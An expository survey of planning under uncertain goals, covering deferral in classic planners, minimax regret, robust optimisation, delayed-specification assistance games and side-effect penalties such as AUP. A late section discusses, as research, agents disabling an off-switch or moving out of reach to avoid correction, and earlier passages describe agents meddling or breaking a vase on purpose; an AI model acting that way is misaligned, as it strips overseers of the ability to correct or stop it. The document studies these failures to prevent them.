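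A planner can save work by postponing details and first checking the conditions that could make the whole plan fail, as Cohen shows with a story about making coffee. The planner has no coffee grinder, and no shop sells one. STRIPS plans a visit to the bank for money and a trip for coffee beans before it finds that it can't get a grinder, so that planning is wasted. ABSTRIPS starts with conditions that no action can change, such as whether a shop exists, and postpones the trip to the bank. It soon finds that making coffee is impossible and plans to buy a cup instead.

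A planner also gains nothing by deferring a choice that has only one option left. When MOLGEN searched for bacteria that satisfied its compatibility constraint, it found only *E. coli*, so it immediately filled in *E. coli* throughout the plan while leaving the choice of vector open.

Deferral also requires the program to have enough knowledge to recognise a conflict. According to Stefik, if MOLGEN fails to add a necessary constraint, it may propose an experiment that won't work in the laboratory. If it has the constraint but doesn't work out how it affects other parts of the plan, it discovers the conflict late and has to backtrack, sometimes so much that it never finishes.

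### Deferring after the work has begun

These planners defer decisions while computing a plan, before anyone carries it out. A wrong guess at that stage wastes computing time, and the planner can undo it completely. An assistant that doesn't know the goal has to defer decisions while it works, when materials spoil, people wait, and some actions, such as painting a ladder, can't be undone.

Working out constraints can still help such an assistant, because it may reveal more steps that are safe to take early. Suppose a technician has to order supplies while four of MOLGEN's combinations remain. All four use *E. coli*, the same enzyme and the same linker, so she can order those immediately. Before MOLGEN applied any constraints, there were three possible bacteria, and ordering one would have been a guess. The three safe orders are like reward-robust actions, and finding them took only computation.

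The remaining choice is easier for the technician than for an assistant that doesn't know its goal. According to MOLGEN, any of the four combinations will produce rat insulin, so she can pick one at random. Alice's robot has three possible fillings, and only one is right. It can't work out which by reasoning more about pies, so it needs information from Alice.

The idea of a threat applies better. Suppose a helper knows that the owner wants the ladder painted, but the owner is out and may want the ceiling painted today as well. Painting the ladder is part of the plan under both candidate rewards, but doing it first threatens a causal link in the plan for painting both, because the helper needs a dry ladder to paint the ceiling. The helper can find this out by checking its next step against the plan for every candidate reward. It should fetch the paint and the ladder, and hold off on painting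 if the owner will be back soon. If the owner won't be back until tomorrow, waiting achieves nothing, and the helper may as well paint the ladder today and let it dry overnight.

MOLGEN couldn't make that last judgement. Stefik says its representation of time was inadequate and it had no way to state a constraint on the whole plan, such as a limit on how long the plan takes to carry out. He knew of no planning program that could reason realistically about the future, which would require it to understand the limits of its own knowledge.

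NOAH went a little further towards combining planning and acting. As Cohen describes, it gave a human apprentice instructions for assembling machinery, and it could postpone the details until the apprentice needed them. It might tell a trained engineer only to bolt a bracket to a frame, but give a novice the same job in smaller steps. If something unexpected happened during the work, NOAH could patch the plan and continue. The apprentice's progress could change how NOAH reached the goal, but the goal was fixed before the first instruction.

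## Choosing a policy by its worst regret

NOAH and MOLGEN could evaluate a plan by whether it reached a known goal. An assistant with several candidate rewards can't do that, because a plan may be excellent under one and useless under another. It needs a rule for comparing policies across the whole set, and minimax regret is one such rule. For each policy, the assistant works out the most it could lose compared with someone who knew the true reward, then picks the policy with the smallest such loss.

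Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply the rule to MDPs in which the planner knows what the actions do, but knows only that the reward lies in some set. They say people struggle to state a reward exactly because they have to turn preferences into numbers for every state and action, and because they easily confuse immediate reward with long-term value. For example, a cook may rate a full pot of stock highly only because of the soup it makes possible.

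### Regret under the worst reward

Regan and Boutilier describe a policy by its visitation frequencies. The frequency f(s,a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later occurrences discounted. The policy's value, written r·f, is the sum over all states and actions of each frequency times its reward.

The regret of a policy under a single reward r is how far it falls short of the best policy for r:

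R(f, r) = (the largest r·g over all policies g) − r·f

Its maximum regret is its regret under whichever reward in the set ℛ makes that shortfall largest:

MR(f, ℛ) = the largest R(f, r) over all r in ℛ

Minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret that any policy can achieve:

MMR(ℛ) = the smallest MR(f, ℛ) over all policies f

These definitions amount to a game in which the assistant chooses a policy and an adversary then chooses the reward that maximizes the policy's regret. The adversary represents the worst case and isn't meant to describe the person. If the policy's maximum regret is 5 points, no other policy could have beaten it by more than 5, whatever the person turns out to want. This guarantee doesn't depend on any probabilities.

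Most earlier work on robust MDPs used the maximin rule, which picks the policy with the highest value under its least favourable reward. Maximin and minimax regret can choose different policies even with only two policies and two rewards.

| Policy | Value under reward 1 | Value under reward 2 | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

The best-worst-case rule picks D, which guarantees at least 1 point. Minimax regret picks A, because A earns at most 1 point less than the better policy, while D can earn 9 less. The best-worst-case rule's choice depends on reward 2, even though neither policy can earn much under that reward. Regan and Boutilier prefer regret because it penalises a policy under a reward only if another policy would have done better under the same reward.

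Regret also has a weakness, which is that it depends on how the rewards are scaled relative to each other. Multiplying every value under reward 2 by ten changes D's values to (1, 10) and leaves A's at (10, 0). The largest regret is now 10 for A and 9 for D, so the assistant switches to D. The scaling doesn't change which policy is best under reward 2, so watching what the person prefers may not show which scale is right. Whoever writes down the candidate rewards has to put them on a common scale.

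The choice can also depend on a policy that the assistant never uses. Suppose we add a policy E with values (−20, 20) to the original pair. The worst regret is now 20 points for A, 19 for D and 30 for E, so adding E makes an assistant that must pick one policy switch from A to D. Regan and Boutilier credit the criterion to Leonard Savage and note that he suggested it without endorsing it.

### Hedging with a compromise or a coin

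A policy can have the smallest maximum regret without being best under any single reward on the list.

| Policy | Value under reward 1 | Value under reward 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| A or B, by a fair coin | 5 | 5 | 5 |

C is never more than 4 points short of the best option, so minimax regret picks it. If C isn't available, the assistant should toss a coin between A and B, which averages 5 points under either reward and halves the largest regret. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) notes that hedging in general requires random policies. Randomising also helps a little with A and D, where choosing A nine times in ten lowers the largest regret from 1 to 0.9.

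The coin toss lowers the worst regret because the adversary must choose the reward before seeing how the coin lands. If the adversary could wait, the regret would be 10 again. A coin toss is also a strange compromise for a person who needs help only once, because they get either 10 or nothing, while C gives them 6 for certain.

### Finding the policy

Regan and Boutilier look for the policy f and the smallest number δ for which r·g − r·f ≤ δ holds for every reward r in the set and every policy g. This gives infinitely many constraints, but few of them matter, so their program uses Benders' decomposition, starting with few or no constraints and adding more as needed. It finds the policy with the least regret against the rewards collected so far, then searches the whole set for the reward under which that policy has the most regret. If that regret is larger than δ, the program adds the reward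 to its collection and repeats.

With A, B and C, it needs three rounds.

| Round | Rewards collected | Policy chosen | Regret against the collection | Largest regret over the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A (arbitrary) | 0 | 10, under reward 2 |
| 2 | Reward 2 | B | 0 | 10, under reward 1 |
| 3 | Rewards 1 and 2 | C | 4 | 4, under either |

The program stops when the last two columns agree. If it has to stop earlier, the true minimax regret lies between them. In Regan and Boutilier's tests, the gap between the two shrank very quickly in the early rounds.

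Searching the whole set is the slow part. For a short list of candidates, such as three dinners, a program can solve one ordinary MDP per dinner and then use a single linear program, which computers solve efficiently, to find the best policy, including random mixes. But Regan and Boutilier allow separate bounds on every reward. The largest regret then occurs at a corner of the set, where each reward is at one of its bounds, and 50 rewards give 2⁵⁰ corners, about a million billion. Oh reports that Xu and Mannor proved the problem NP-hard in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes* (2009), so an efficient method for every case probably doesn't exist. Regan and Boutilier's exact search needs a yes-or-no variable for every pair of state and action. When they let these variables take fractional values, the search was much faster, and the error in minimax regret averaged well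 under 10%.

Oh narrows the search to nondominated policies, those optimal for at least one reward in the set. C qualifies even though it is best under neither reward 1 nor reward 2, because sets of this kind also contain every blend of their rewards, and under an even blend C is worth 6 while A and B are worth 5. A policy worth 4 under both rewards would never be useful, because the coin toss beats it. Oh's algorithm finds the nondominated policies by moving between neighbouring regions of the reward set, and runs orders of magnitude faster than the earlier method. There can still be a great many nondominated policies.

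Planners often solve an MDP one step at a time, working backwards from the end. With minimax regret, this method would let the adversary change the reward at every step, so the friend could want soup while the helper measures rice, then risotto once the soup is on the stove. Rigter and colleagues prove that the stepwise method is exact when the uncertainty at each step is independent of the uncertainty at other steps. A person's goal usually doesn't meet this condition, since wanting soup affects the value of every step. For such cases, Rigter and colleagues let the adversary change its choice only every n steps. A larger n makes the answer more accurate but the computation slower.

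### Asking until the regret is small enough

A program that can compute minimax regret can use it to decide whether to ask the person anything more. In Regan and Boutilier's method, the program asks whether the reward for a particular action in a particular state is at least some amount b. It sets b halfway between the current bounds, so either answer halves the interval. If the bounds are 60 and 100, it asks whether the reward is at least 80. Few people could answer that directly, and Regan and Boutilier suggest rephrasing it as a choice between two outcomes, one of which involves chance.

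They compare two strategies for choosing the question. With "halve largest gap", the assistant asks about the reward with the widest interval. With "current solution", it multiplies the width of each interval by how often its own policy, or the adversary's preferred one, visits that state and takes that action, then asks about the reward with the largest product. It wouldn't ask Shah's question about hiding from Martians unless one of the two policies had some chance of reaching a state where Martians had landed.

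The first tests used 20 randomly generated MDPs, each with ten states, five actions and 50 unknown rewards. With policies chosen by minimax regret, "current solution" reduced the maximum regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. The program usually had a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions and needed the rest to prove it. By the end, the reward intervals still had 67.8% of their original total length, so the program could find an optimal policy without learning most of what the person valued. "Halve largest gap" left 15.6% of the original length but reduced regret more slowly.

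The other test was a computing problem in which a manager divides three units of resource between two servers as demand changes. The problem has 90 states and ten actions, which make 900 state-action pairs. Each question takes a lot of computation because a server has to run simulations to answer it. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the pairs. When the program chose policies by their worst case instead, the same question strategy spread its questions over 68% of the pairs.

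Both tests are small, and the simulated answers were always correct. Regan and Boutilier leave mistaken answers to later work. (Another line of research uses regret to choose questions about a robot's side effects.)

The program asks all of its questions before the assistant acts. Regan and Boutilier let it ask about any state and action, wherever the assistant is, so it never has to weigh learning against doing the task. It asks until the remaining regret is acceptable, and then the assistant follows the policy. This is two-phase reward learning with a worst-case rule for ending the first phase.

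Alice's pie shows what such an assistant misses. While she is out, picking a filling at random leaves a regret of two thirds of 100, or about 67. Suppose the assistant may start work once the regret is below 10. The regret from the next step on is still 67 whether it makes the crust or waits, because waiting lowers the best score still available along with the assistant's own score. A rule based only on this number gives the assistant no reason to make the crust while it waits. It would stand idle until Alice came home, and lose a point by making the crust late. The loss would be larger if there were more shared work to do and she stayed out longer.

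### First decisions that suit every answer

To value the crust properly, the model has to include the fact that an answer will arrive partway through the work. Operational researchers have had such models since the 1950s. *Linear Programming under Uncertainty* (Dantzig, 1955) divides activities into two or more stages. The planner has to fix only the first-stage quantities at the start. Later quantities can depend on the planner's earlier decisions and on the demand that has appeared since.

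For an assistant, let x be the first decision, θ the true goal and y the decision it makes after learning θ. With minimax regret as the rule, it chooses x to minimise

the largest value, over all θ, of V*_θ − (the largest V_θ(x, y) over all y)

where V_θ(x, y) is the score under goal θ and V*_θ is the best score possible under that goal. The assistant chooses x before θ is revealed, so x has to be the same in every scenario. It chooses y afterwards, so y can differ. Here x includes making the crust, and y is the filling.

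In the example with A, B and C, suppose the assistant can postpone its choice until it learns the true reward, but loses c points by waiting. It will then choose correctly between A and B and score 10 − c, so its regret is c whichever reward is true. Postponing beats C if c is less than 4, and beats the coin if c is less than 5.

In the kitchen, the rule makes the helper very cautious. When the phone call lasts ten minutes, waiting for the answer has a maximum regret of 9 points, while pouring the stock over the rice at once has a regret of 90 if the friend wants soup. Minimax regret therefore favours waiting even if the helper is 99% sure the friend wants rice, although pouring would then have the higher expected score. Because the rule does not take probabilities into account, it is a poor choice when the helper has good ones. It makes more sense when the helper has no basis for estimating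 them, or when ending up with no dinner would be intolerable.

Dantzig assumes that some choice remains possible later, whatever the planner does in the first stage. After an assistant pours away the stock for a soup, this assumption holds only if serving the wrong dinner counts as a choice. So the assistant also has to check how good the remaining choices are under each goal.

Ben-Tal, Goryashko and colleagues (2004), in *Adjustable Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, brought the same division into robust optimisation, which plans for a set of possibilities instead of relying on probabilities. Their "non-adjustable" variables need values before the uncertain data appear, and their "adjustable" ones can wait. The lecture *Adjustable Robust Multistage Optimization* gives a small example of how much waiting can save. The planner wants to make x₁ as small as possible, subject to

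x₂ ≥ ½ζx₁ + 1 and x₁ ≥ (2 − ζ)x₂

where ζ is an unknown number between 0 and some limit ρ below 1. If the planner has to fix both quantities in advance, x₂ must be large enough for ζ = ρ, while x₁ must be large enough for ζ = 0. Together these requirements force x₁ to be at least 2/(1 − ρ), which is 20 when ρ is 0.9 and 200 when it is 0.99. If x₂ can wait until ζ is known, x₁ never has to exceed 4. The fixed plan is so expensive because it pays for two worst cases that can't happen together.

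The lecture also considers a manager who can pay to speed up jobs in a building project. The manager can wait to decide about a job until it is ready to start, when they know how long the jobs before it took. But what they know depends partly on which jobs they hurried earlier, and this makes the full problem extremely complicated. An assistant that can choose when to ask has the same difficulty, because its earlier decisions affect when the answer arrives. The lecture avoids this difficulty by letting the decision about each job depend only on jobs that must come before it, whichever jobs were hurried.

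Even without that complication, it is hard for the planner to find a rule that gives a decision for every possible revelation. Ben-Tal and colleagues limit the search to rules that add a fixed amount to multiples of the revealed numbers, such as ordering 20 loaves plus half of yesterday's sales. Alice's robot needs only a list of three answers with a filling for each.

The problem can still be hard when the list of scenarios is short. In *Adjustable robust optimization with discrete uncertainty*, Lefebvre, Malaguti and Monaci cite a proof by Buchheim and Kurtz that worst-case problems in which only the objective is uncertain are NP-hard with just two scenarios if the first decisions are all yes-or-no. The linear program for the three dinners avoids this difficulty because it can mix policies at random.

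### Preparing a few policies in advance

Sometimes an assistant, or the organisation running it, will learn the true situation but won't be able to work out a new policy at that point. Two papers from August 2026 study how to prepare a small set of policies beforehand. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rescue team preparing for a disaster area that could have any of several layouts. The team will survey the area before it sets out, but it can't practise a separate plan for every layout. It needs k plans chosen so that, whichever layout it finds, at least one of them has low regret.

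The best set of policies may not contain the best single policy. Given A, B and C, an assistant that can prepare only one policy should choose C, which has a worst regret of 4. If it can prepare two, it should choose A and B. Each has a worst regret of 10 alone, but together they leave no regret once the assistant knows the reward.

Lutz and colleagues consider only policies that choose one definite action in each state. They prove that finding the best set is NP-hard even when k is 1, by encoding a logic puzzle as a planning problem. Each possible environment represents one condition of the puzzle, and a policy has zero regret only if it satisfies them all. Their program, KAPS, searches for the policies and decides which environments should share one at the same time. In 13 single-policy tests with a five-minute limit, KAPS proved its answer optimal in nine, and an older exact method did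 so in three.

They also tested larger sets on six kinds of problem, including a machine-maintenance task in which the costs of labour and materials were uncertain. Regret always fell most when they went from one policy to two, and in two of the six problems the second policy eliminated it. This won't hold everywhere. Alice has three fillings to choose from, and a robot that has prepared only apple and blueberry still has a regret of 100 if she wants cherry, the same worst case as with one recipe. Adding the third recipe removes the regret.

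*Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) studies sets of policies when the effects of actions, rather than the reward, are uncertain. In its example, a mechanical device slips by an unknown amount between 0 and 1, and its chance of success falls with the square of the distance between the true slip and the setting in use. One setting in the middle has a worst regret of 1/4. Three evenly spaced settings reduce that to 1/16, and five reduce it to 1/64. These figures assume that the device ends up using the best of its settings. In practice it has to find that setting by trying them out, and the figures exclude any performance lost while it does so.

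In the problem Lutz and colleagues study, the true environment becomes known before the first action. They contrast this with two-stage versions in which all the prepared plans share a first decision. Alice's robot needs such a set. Its three plans can all begin with the same crust and differ only in the filling, so it can start before she comes home. Three plans with a different but equally good crust for each filling would also have zero regret by Lutz and colleagues' measure, but the robot couldn't start any of them before she arrives without guessing which filling she wants.

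## Agents that will be told the true reward later

Dantzig's planner has to fix some quantities early, but it knows at which stage the missing numbers will appear. An assistant often doesn't know when it will learn the true reward. In a delayed specification assistance game, the person reveals the true reward at a random time, and the assistant has to decide how to act until then. Turner and colleagues give the examples of a restaurant kitchen that starts work before anyone has ordered, and an Uber driver who has to choose where to wait between fares without knowing where the next customer will want to go.

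The game is simpler than the one with Alice's pie. In each step, the person either does nothing or announces the whole reward function. The assistant can't ask what the reward is, and nothing it does affects when the announcement comes. It learns nothing about the true reward from the person's silence. Once it knows the reward, it has an ordinary MDP to solve, so the only thing left to work out is the policy it follows before then, which Turner and colleagues call the prefix policy.

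### Reward now and ability later

Suppose the announcement comes at step t. Until then the assistant can expect to earn R̄(s), the candidates' average reward, in each state s it visits. From step t on, it can follow the best policy for the true reward from wherever it is standing. The value of a prefix policy is therefore the average, over the possible times t and the states it visits, of

R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γ^(t−1) R̄(s_(t−1)) + γ^t × (the average of V*_R(s_t) over the candidate rewards R)

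This is Theorem 2.7 in Turner and colleagues, apart from a constant factor. They write the last part using POWER, which is the average optimal value without the current step's reward, rescaled.

If the announcement never comes, only the average reward matters, and the assistant should behave like a two-phase robot that has finished learning. If every state has the same average reward, only the last term matters, and the assistant should go wherever it will be most able to pursue the candidate rewards once the true one is announced. The driver is close to this second case, because drivers can earn nothing until the app assigns a customer. The driver should therefore wait where the probable customers are quick to reach.

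The theorem averages over the candidate rewards, so an action doesn't have to be good under all of them. An assistant that follows the theorem may ruin its chances of doing well under an unlikely reward if it gains enough under the others.

### A constant chance of an answer

In general, the best prefix policy depends on the clock. Theorem 2.9 removes this complication by assuming that the answer arrives with the same probability p at every step. Turner and colleagues suggest this as a default when designers know only the average wait, because it adds the fewest assumptions about the timing. An average wait of 20 steps means p = 1/20. The assistant can then find its prefix policy by solving an ordinary MDP with the reward

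R′(s) = (1 − p) × E[R(s)] + p × E[V*_R(s)]

and the discount factor (1 − p)γ, where E is the average over candidate rewards. With probability p the answer arrives and the assistant can use whatever abilities it has kept. Otherwise it earns the average reward and carries on. Because each step may be the last one before the answer, later steps of the prefix policy count for less, which is why the discount factor shrinks.

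Suppose an agent is in a corridor between rooms A and B. One room gives a reward of 1 per step, while the other room and the corridor give 0. Each room is equally likely to be the rewarding one. The agent can't leave a room once it enters, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

One point per step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An agent in A will get either 10 or 0, so E[V*_R(A)] is 5. An agent in the corridor that learns the answer can enter the right room on the next step, so its position is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 whichever room pays. The average reward is ½ in A and 0 in the corridor, which gives

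R′(A) = (1 − p) × ½ + p × 5 = 0.5 + 4.5p

R′(corridor) = (1 − p) × 0 + p × 9 = 9p

The agent can stay in either place indefinitely, so it only has to compare these two numbers. Waiting in the corridor is better when 9p > 0.5 + 4.5p, or p > 1/9. This means the average wait must be less than nine steps.

| Chance of an answer at each step | Average wait | Expected total if it waits | Expected total if it enters A at once |
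|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 20 steps | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| 1/9 | 9 steps | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1/5 | 5 steps | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| 1/2 | 2 steps | 7.4 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1 step | 8.1 | 4.5 |

An agent that ranks actions by their average Q-values always acts as if it were in the last row. A two-phase agent expects no answer and goes straight into a room. The theorem covers both kinds of agent and those in between, provided someone can supply p.

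The threshold also depends on how unequal the candidates' probabilities are. If A has an 80% chance of being the room that has the reward, waiting is better only when p exceeds 4/9. At 90% or more, waiting is never better, because even one step of delay loses at least as much expected reward as the risk of choosing wrongly.

It also matters that the agent cannot leave B. If it could, it should wait there, since it would earn half a point per step on average and could still reach A through the corridor. Entering B would then be like making the pie crust, which may be useful and rules nothing out.

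Because p is constant, the agent learns nothing from how long it has already waited. If waiting was right at the first step, it is still right after fifty steps without an announcement. By contrast, a cook whose friend had been on the phone for three hours would begin to suspect that p was smaller than she had thought. Whether the agent should wait also depends on whether it knows when the announcement will come. If it knew that the announcement would come at exactly step t, waiting would be better only for t up to 6. When the arrival time is random, waiting can be as good as not waiting even if the average wait is nine steps, because the announcement sometimes comes early, when the agent has lost little to discounting.

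### Building on a wilderness

Economists studied much the same problem in the 1970s, with wilderness in place of the corridor. A developer can build on the land now or later, but can't turn it back into wilderness, and in the meantime people may learn how much the wilderness is worth. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, showed that a decision-maker who allows for this learning puts a higher value on preservation than one who ignores it. Arrow and Fisher's result doesn't depend on risk aversion. The OECD defines the extra amount, called quasi-option value, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

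In the last row of the corridor table, the agent will learn the true reward after one step, so waiting is worth 8.1. If it waited a step and then had to choose without knowing the true reward, it could expect only 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05. The quasi-option value of staying in the corridor is therefore 8.1 − 4.05 = 4.05. But the advantage of waiting over entering A now is only 8.1 − 4.5 = 3.6, because a step of delay alone reduces the expected value by 0.45.

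Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes quasi-option value, which is the value of learning given that the option remains open, from the option value that Dixit and Pindyck use for investments, which is the net value of keeping the option open. An assistant deciding whether to wait needs the net value, because quasi-option value leaves out what is lost by delaying.

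The case for caution is clearest when the choice is all or nothing. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) found that some of Hanemann's conclusions about option value need to be modified when the developer can build on part of the land. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the prospect of learning makes early decisions more cautious in more cases than economists had recognised, but the effect can fail when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. A helper that can pour half the stock over the rice also has a choice of degree, so the all-or-nothing results may not apply to it.

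### Penalties for changing what the agent can do

Theorem 2.9 requires a probability for every reward the person might have, and designers rarely know these probabilities. Designers can instead protect the agent's ability to pursue other goals in general, hoping that the right one is among them. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, imagine designers who write a reward, watch how the agent behaves, and then correct the reward. A correction is enough if a factory robot goes to the wrong place, but it comes too late if the robot has already broken an expensive machine.

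Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent n extra reward functions R₁ to R_n and subtracts a penalty for changing how well it could pursue them. In the form that Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli later tested, the agent's reward is

R_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − (λ/n) × (the sum over i of |Q*_Ri(s,a) − Q*_Ri(s,∅)|)

where ∅ means doing nothing and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the extra rewards are the two in the corridor example, entering A raises one Q-value from 8.1 to 9 and lowers the other from 8.1 to 0. The average change is 4.5, so the penalty is 4.5λ. The impact rule of Krasheninnikov and his colleagues would count only the fall.

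The extra rewards can be random. In the 2019 tests, five were enough to stop an agent from pushing a crate into a corner, although none was designed to protect crates. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals tend to increase and decrease together.

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) use a bonus instead of a penalty. They suppose the agent will get a second, unknown task in the same environment, and they reward it for how well it could do that task. Each possible task is to reach a particular state, all are equally likely, and reaching a state n steps away is worth γ^n. An agent that breaks a vase loses the part of the bonus that comes from tasks involving the vase. Turner and colleagues describe this as roughly a special case of Theorem 2.9, with one candidate reward per state.

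A simpler bonus would reward the agent for being able to return to its starting state. But a robot making an omelette would lose that bonus when it broke the first egg, and the bonus would then give it no reason to avoid setting the kitchen on fire. The future-task bonus would still be lower after a fire than after an omelette.

Rewarding an agent for keeping future tasks possible can also make it meddle. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds, a person eats a dish of sushi when it reaches the end of a conveyor belt. Once the sushi is eaten, no later task can involve it, so the agent goes out of its way to take it off the belt. They fix this with a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, and give the agent credit for a future task only as far as the task would also have been possible under the baseline. The agent then gains nothing by saving sushi that the person was going to eat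 anyway. With exact calculations, the agent with a baseline left the sushi alone and caused no side effects in the other worlds where they could run it. A neural network approximation still caused about one side effect per episode in the largest puzzle, compared with three for an agent with no bonus. Their proof that the baseline removes the incentive to meddle covers only environments without chance events.

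The delayed specification game has no such baseline. Whether its solution takes the sushi depends on how much weight the candidate rewards give to the person's lunch. Whoever draws up the list of candidates is therefore responsible for the result, and it is hard to decide how broad that list should be.

The game's solution can still closely resemble AUP. Turner and colleagues show that the assistant can choose its prefix policy by maximising R̄(s) minus a penalty for having less average ability than it would have had after doing nothing. The penalty's weight is p/(1 − p), the odds of learning the reward at a given step. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) writes that these odds go to infinity as p goes to zero, and infers that an agent should be more conservative if it expects a later correction. The odds actually go to zero, so a later correction calls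 for less conservatism, as in the corridor, where a late answer is a reason to commit.

The resemblance is only partial. In the game's formula, subtracting the do-nothing term doesn't change the agent's behaviour, because the agent can't affect that term. AUP puts the comparison inside an absolute value, so there it does change behaviour. Researchers also disagree about what to compare an action with. AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that step. In the 2019 tests, agents that instead used a world they had never touched as the comparison rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues object that the step-by-step comparison can miss delayed damage. An agent that has just opened a door may leave it open and let the wind knock over a vase, because once the door is open, doing nothing leads to the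 same broken vase. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli call the choice of comparison more of an art than a science, and say they haven't derived AUP or any other existing method as a solution to their game.

### Two grid worlds and a thousand rewards

Turner and colleagues instead use the game to test AUP. In Options, the world with the crate, taking the short route to the goal means pushing the crate into the corner. In Damage, a person paces in the agent's way. A plain agent gets reward only for being on the goal, while an AUP agent gets that reward minus the penalty, which is based on 20 random extra reward functions.

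Each agent acts for ten steps. Its score is what it earned in those steps plus the most it could earn from its current position, both measured by a "true" reward that it had never seen. With a discount factor of 0.996, one point per step forever is worth 250 points. The table shows the AUP agent's score minus the plain agent's.

| Measure | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Random rewards on which AUP did better, out of 1,000 | 780 | 493 |
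| Mean difference on random rewards | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Median difference on random rewards | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Difference on the true reward | 472 | 495 |
| Difference on the inverse of the true reward | −2 | −20 |

The true reward in the last two rows gives 1 for being on the goal and −2 for the side effect. AUP scores far higher, as Turner and colleagues expected, because they designed it to pass these tests. The results are more interesting for the inverse reward, which penalises the goal and rewards the side effect, so the plain agent has a head start. But an agent that has left the crate alone can still push it after the correction and loses only 2 points by starting late, while the plain agent can't get the crate out of the corner.

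AUP has a clear advantage on random rewards in Options, but it does no better than chance in Damage. Turner and colleagues say they are unsure why. The AUP agent's score on the true reward shows that it avoids the person in Damage, so running into someone barely affects the score on random rewards.

One possible reason is that a random reward gives an arbitrary value to every arrangement of the grid. The arrangement keeps changing while the person paces, but a collision removes the person, and the agent can then stand still in whichever remaining arrangement has the highest reward. For many random rewards, that could make up for the arrangements the agent can no longer reach. If this guess is right, the ability to pursue random goals is a poor measure of harm in the only one of the two worlds where someone gets hurt.

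Turner and colleagues also tried a penalty without the absolute value, and it produced the same behaviour. As printed, that formula rewards an agent for losing abilities, so it is hard to see why the agent would spare the crate. The formula may have the wrong sign, or these worlds may be too small for the two penalties to produce different behaviour.

AUP has done well in SafeLife, a larger setting made up of puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life, in which an agent can destroy patterns that have nothing to do with its task. Turner reports that AUP, with its default settings and a single random extra reward, earned 98% as much reward as a standard learning algorithm and caused just over half as many side effects. These results don't test the theory directly, because the delayed specification score requires exact solvers and SafeLife is far too large for them.

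### Keeping the off-switch within reach

An agent that protects its own options may resist correction. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent sharing an environment with people may stop them from correcting it so that it can keep pursuing its present objective. It may also wander too far away for them to reach it easily. Their game can't represent an agent blocking correction, because the true reward is announced at the same time whatever the agent does.

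Suppose someone can switch off the agent in the corridor. Once off, it gets no reward under either candidate, so the average value of its position falls from 9 to 0. If the person is about to use the switch, disabling the switch looks like a reward-robust action because it helps under both candidates. It will keep looking that way unless the list includes a candidate under which the person wants the agent off. The problem also arises outside the corridor example. Turner proves that, in a range of environments, most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation.

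This is why AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, disabling the switch raises the agent's Q-values, and a penalty on losses alone doesn't apply to that increase. One of the 2019 tests, called Correction, ends the episode unless the agent disables an off-switch within two steps. A version of AUP that penalised only losses disabled the switch, while the full version, which used a perfect model to look nine steps ahead, did not.

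The model-free version failed because it compared actions only one step ahead, so it counted only a small part of what the agent gained by staying on. It left the off-switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at that setting the agent never finished its task in the other tests. The two worlds in the later study have no off-switch, so the results with a thousand random rewards are not evidence about whether an agent would disable one.

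*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) keeps a version of AUP but ranks it below deferring to people, preserving access to the switch and telling the truth, so the agent can't give up any of these to gain more options. This version still protects the agent's own options. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the same point about AUP and the future-task bonus. Other researchers have tried protecting the person's options instead.

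## Assistants that help while they watch: a simulated kitchen and Minecraft

In Turner's game, the person reveals nothing about the reward before announcing it. Most people who want help are also doing part of the job themselves, and what they do is evidence about what they want. A friend who takes down a bag of rice, for example, probably isn't making soup. Two systems, one tested in a simulated kitchen and the other in the building game Minecraft, learn the goal from this kind of evidence alone, and neither could ask questions in the experiments.

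### Reading the goal from the person's moves

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) defines the hidden-goal MDP, an early form of assistance game. The game has a finite set of goals, and the person's policy depends on the goal, as in the game with Alice's pie. The person and the assistant take turns, and the assistant can always pass.

The assistant sees everything except the person's goal. A kitchen with eight possible recipes is therefore like eight MDPs with the same states, and the assistant doesn't know which one it is in. Each time the person acts, the assistant updates the probability of every goal by Bayes' rule, as Alice's robot does with the fillings.

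Suppose the friend from the first example is now cooking while the helper watches. The friend measures out rice, an action with a probability of 0.5 if the goal is either risotto or pilaf and 0.1 if it is soup. The probability of soup falls from 33% to 9%, and risotto and pilaf rise to 45% each. A helper that has already fetched the onions may get this kind of evidence sooner, since the friend can go straight to a step that differs between the dishes.

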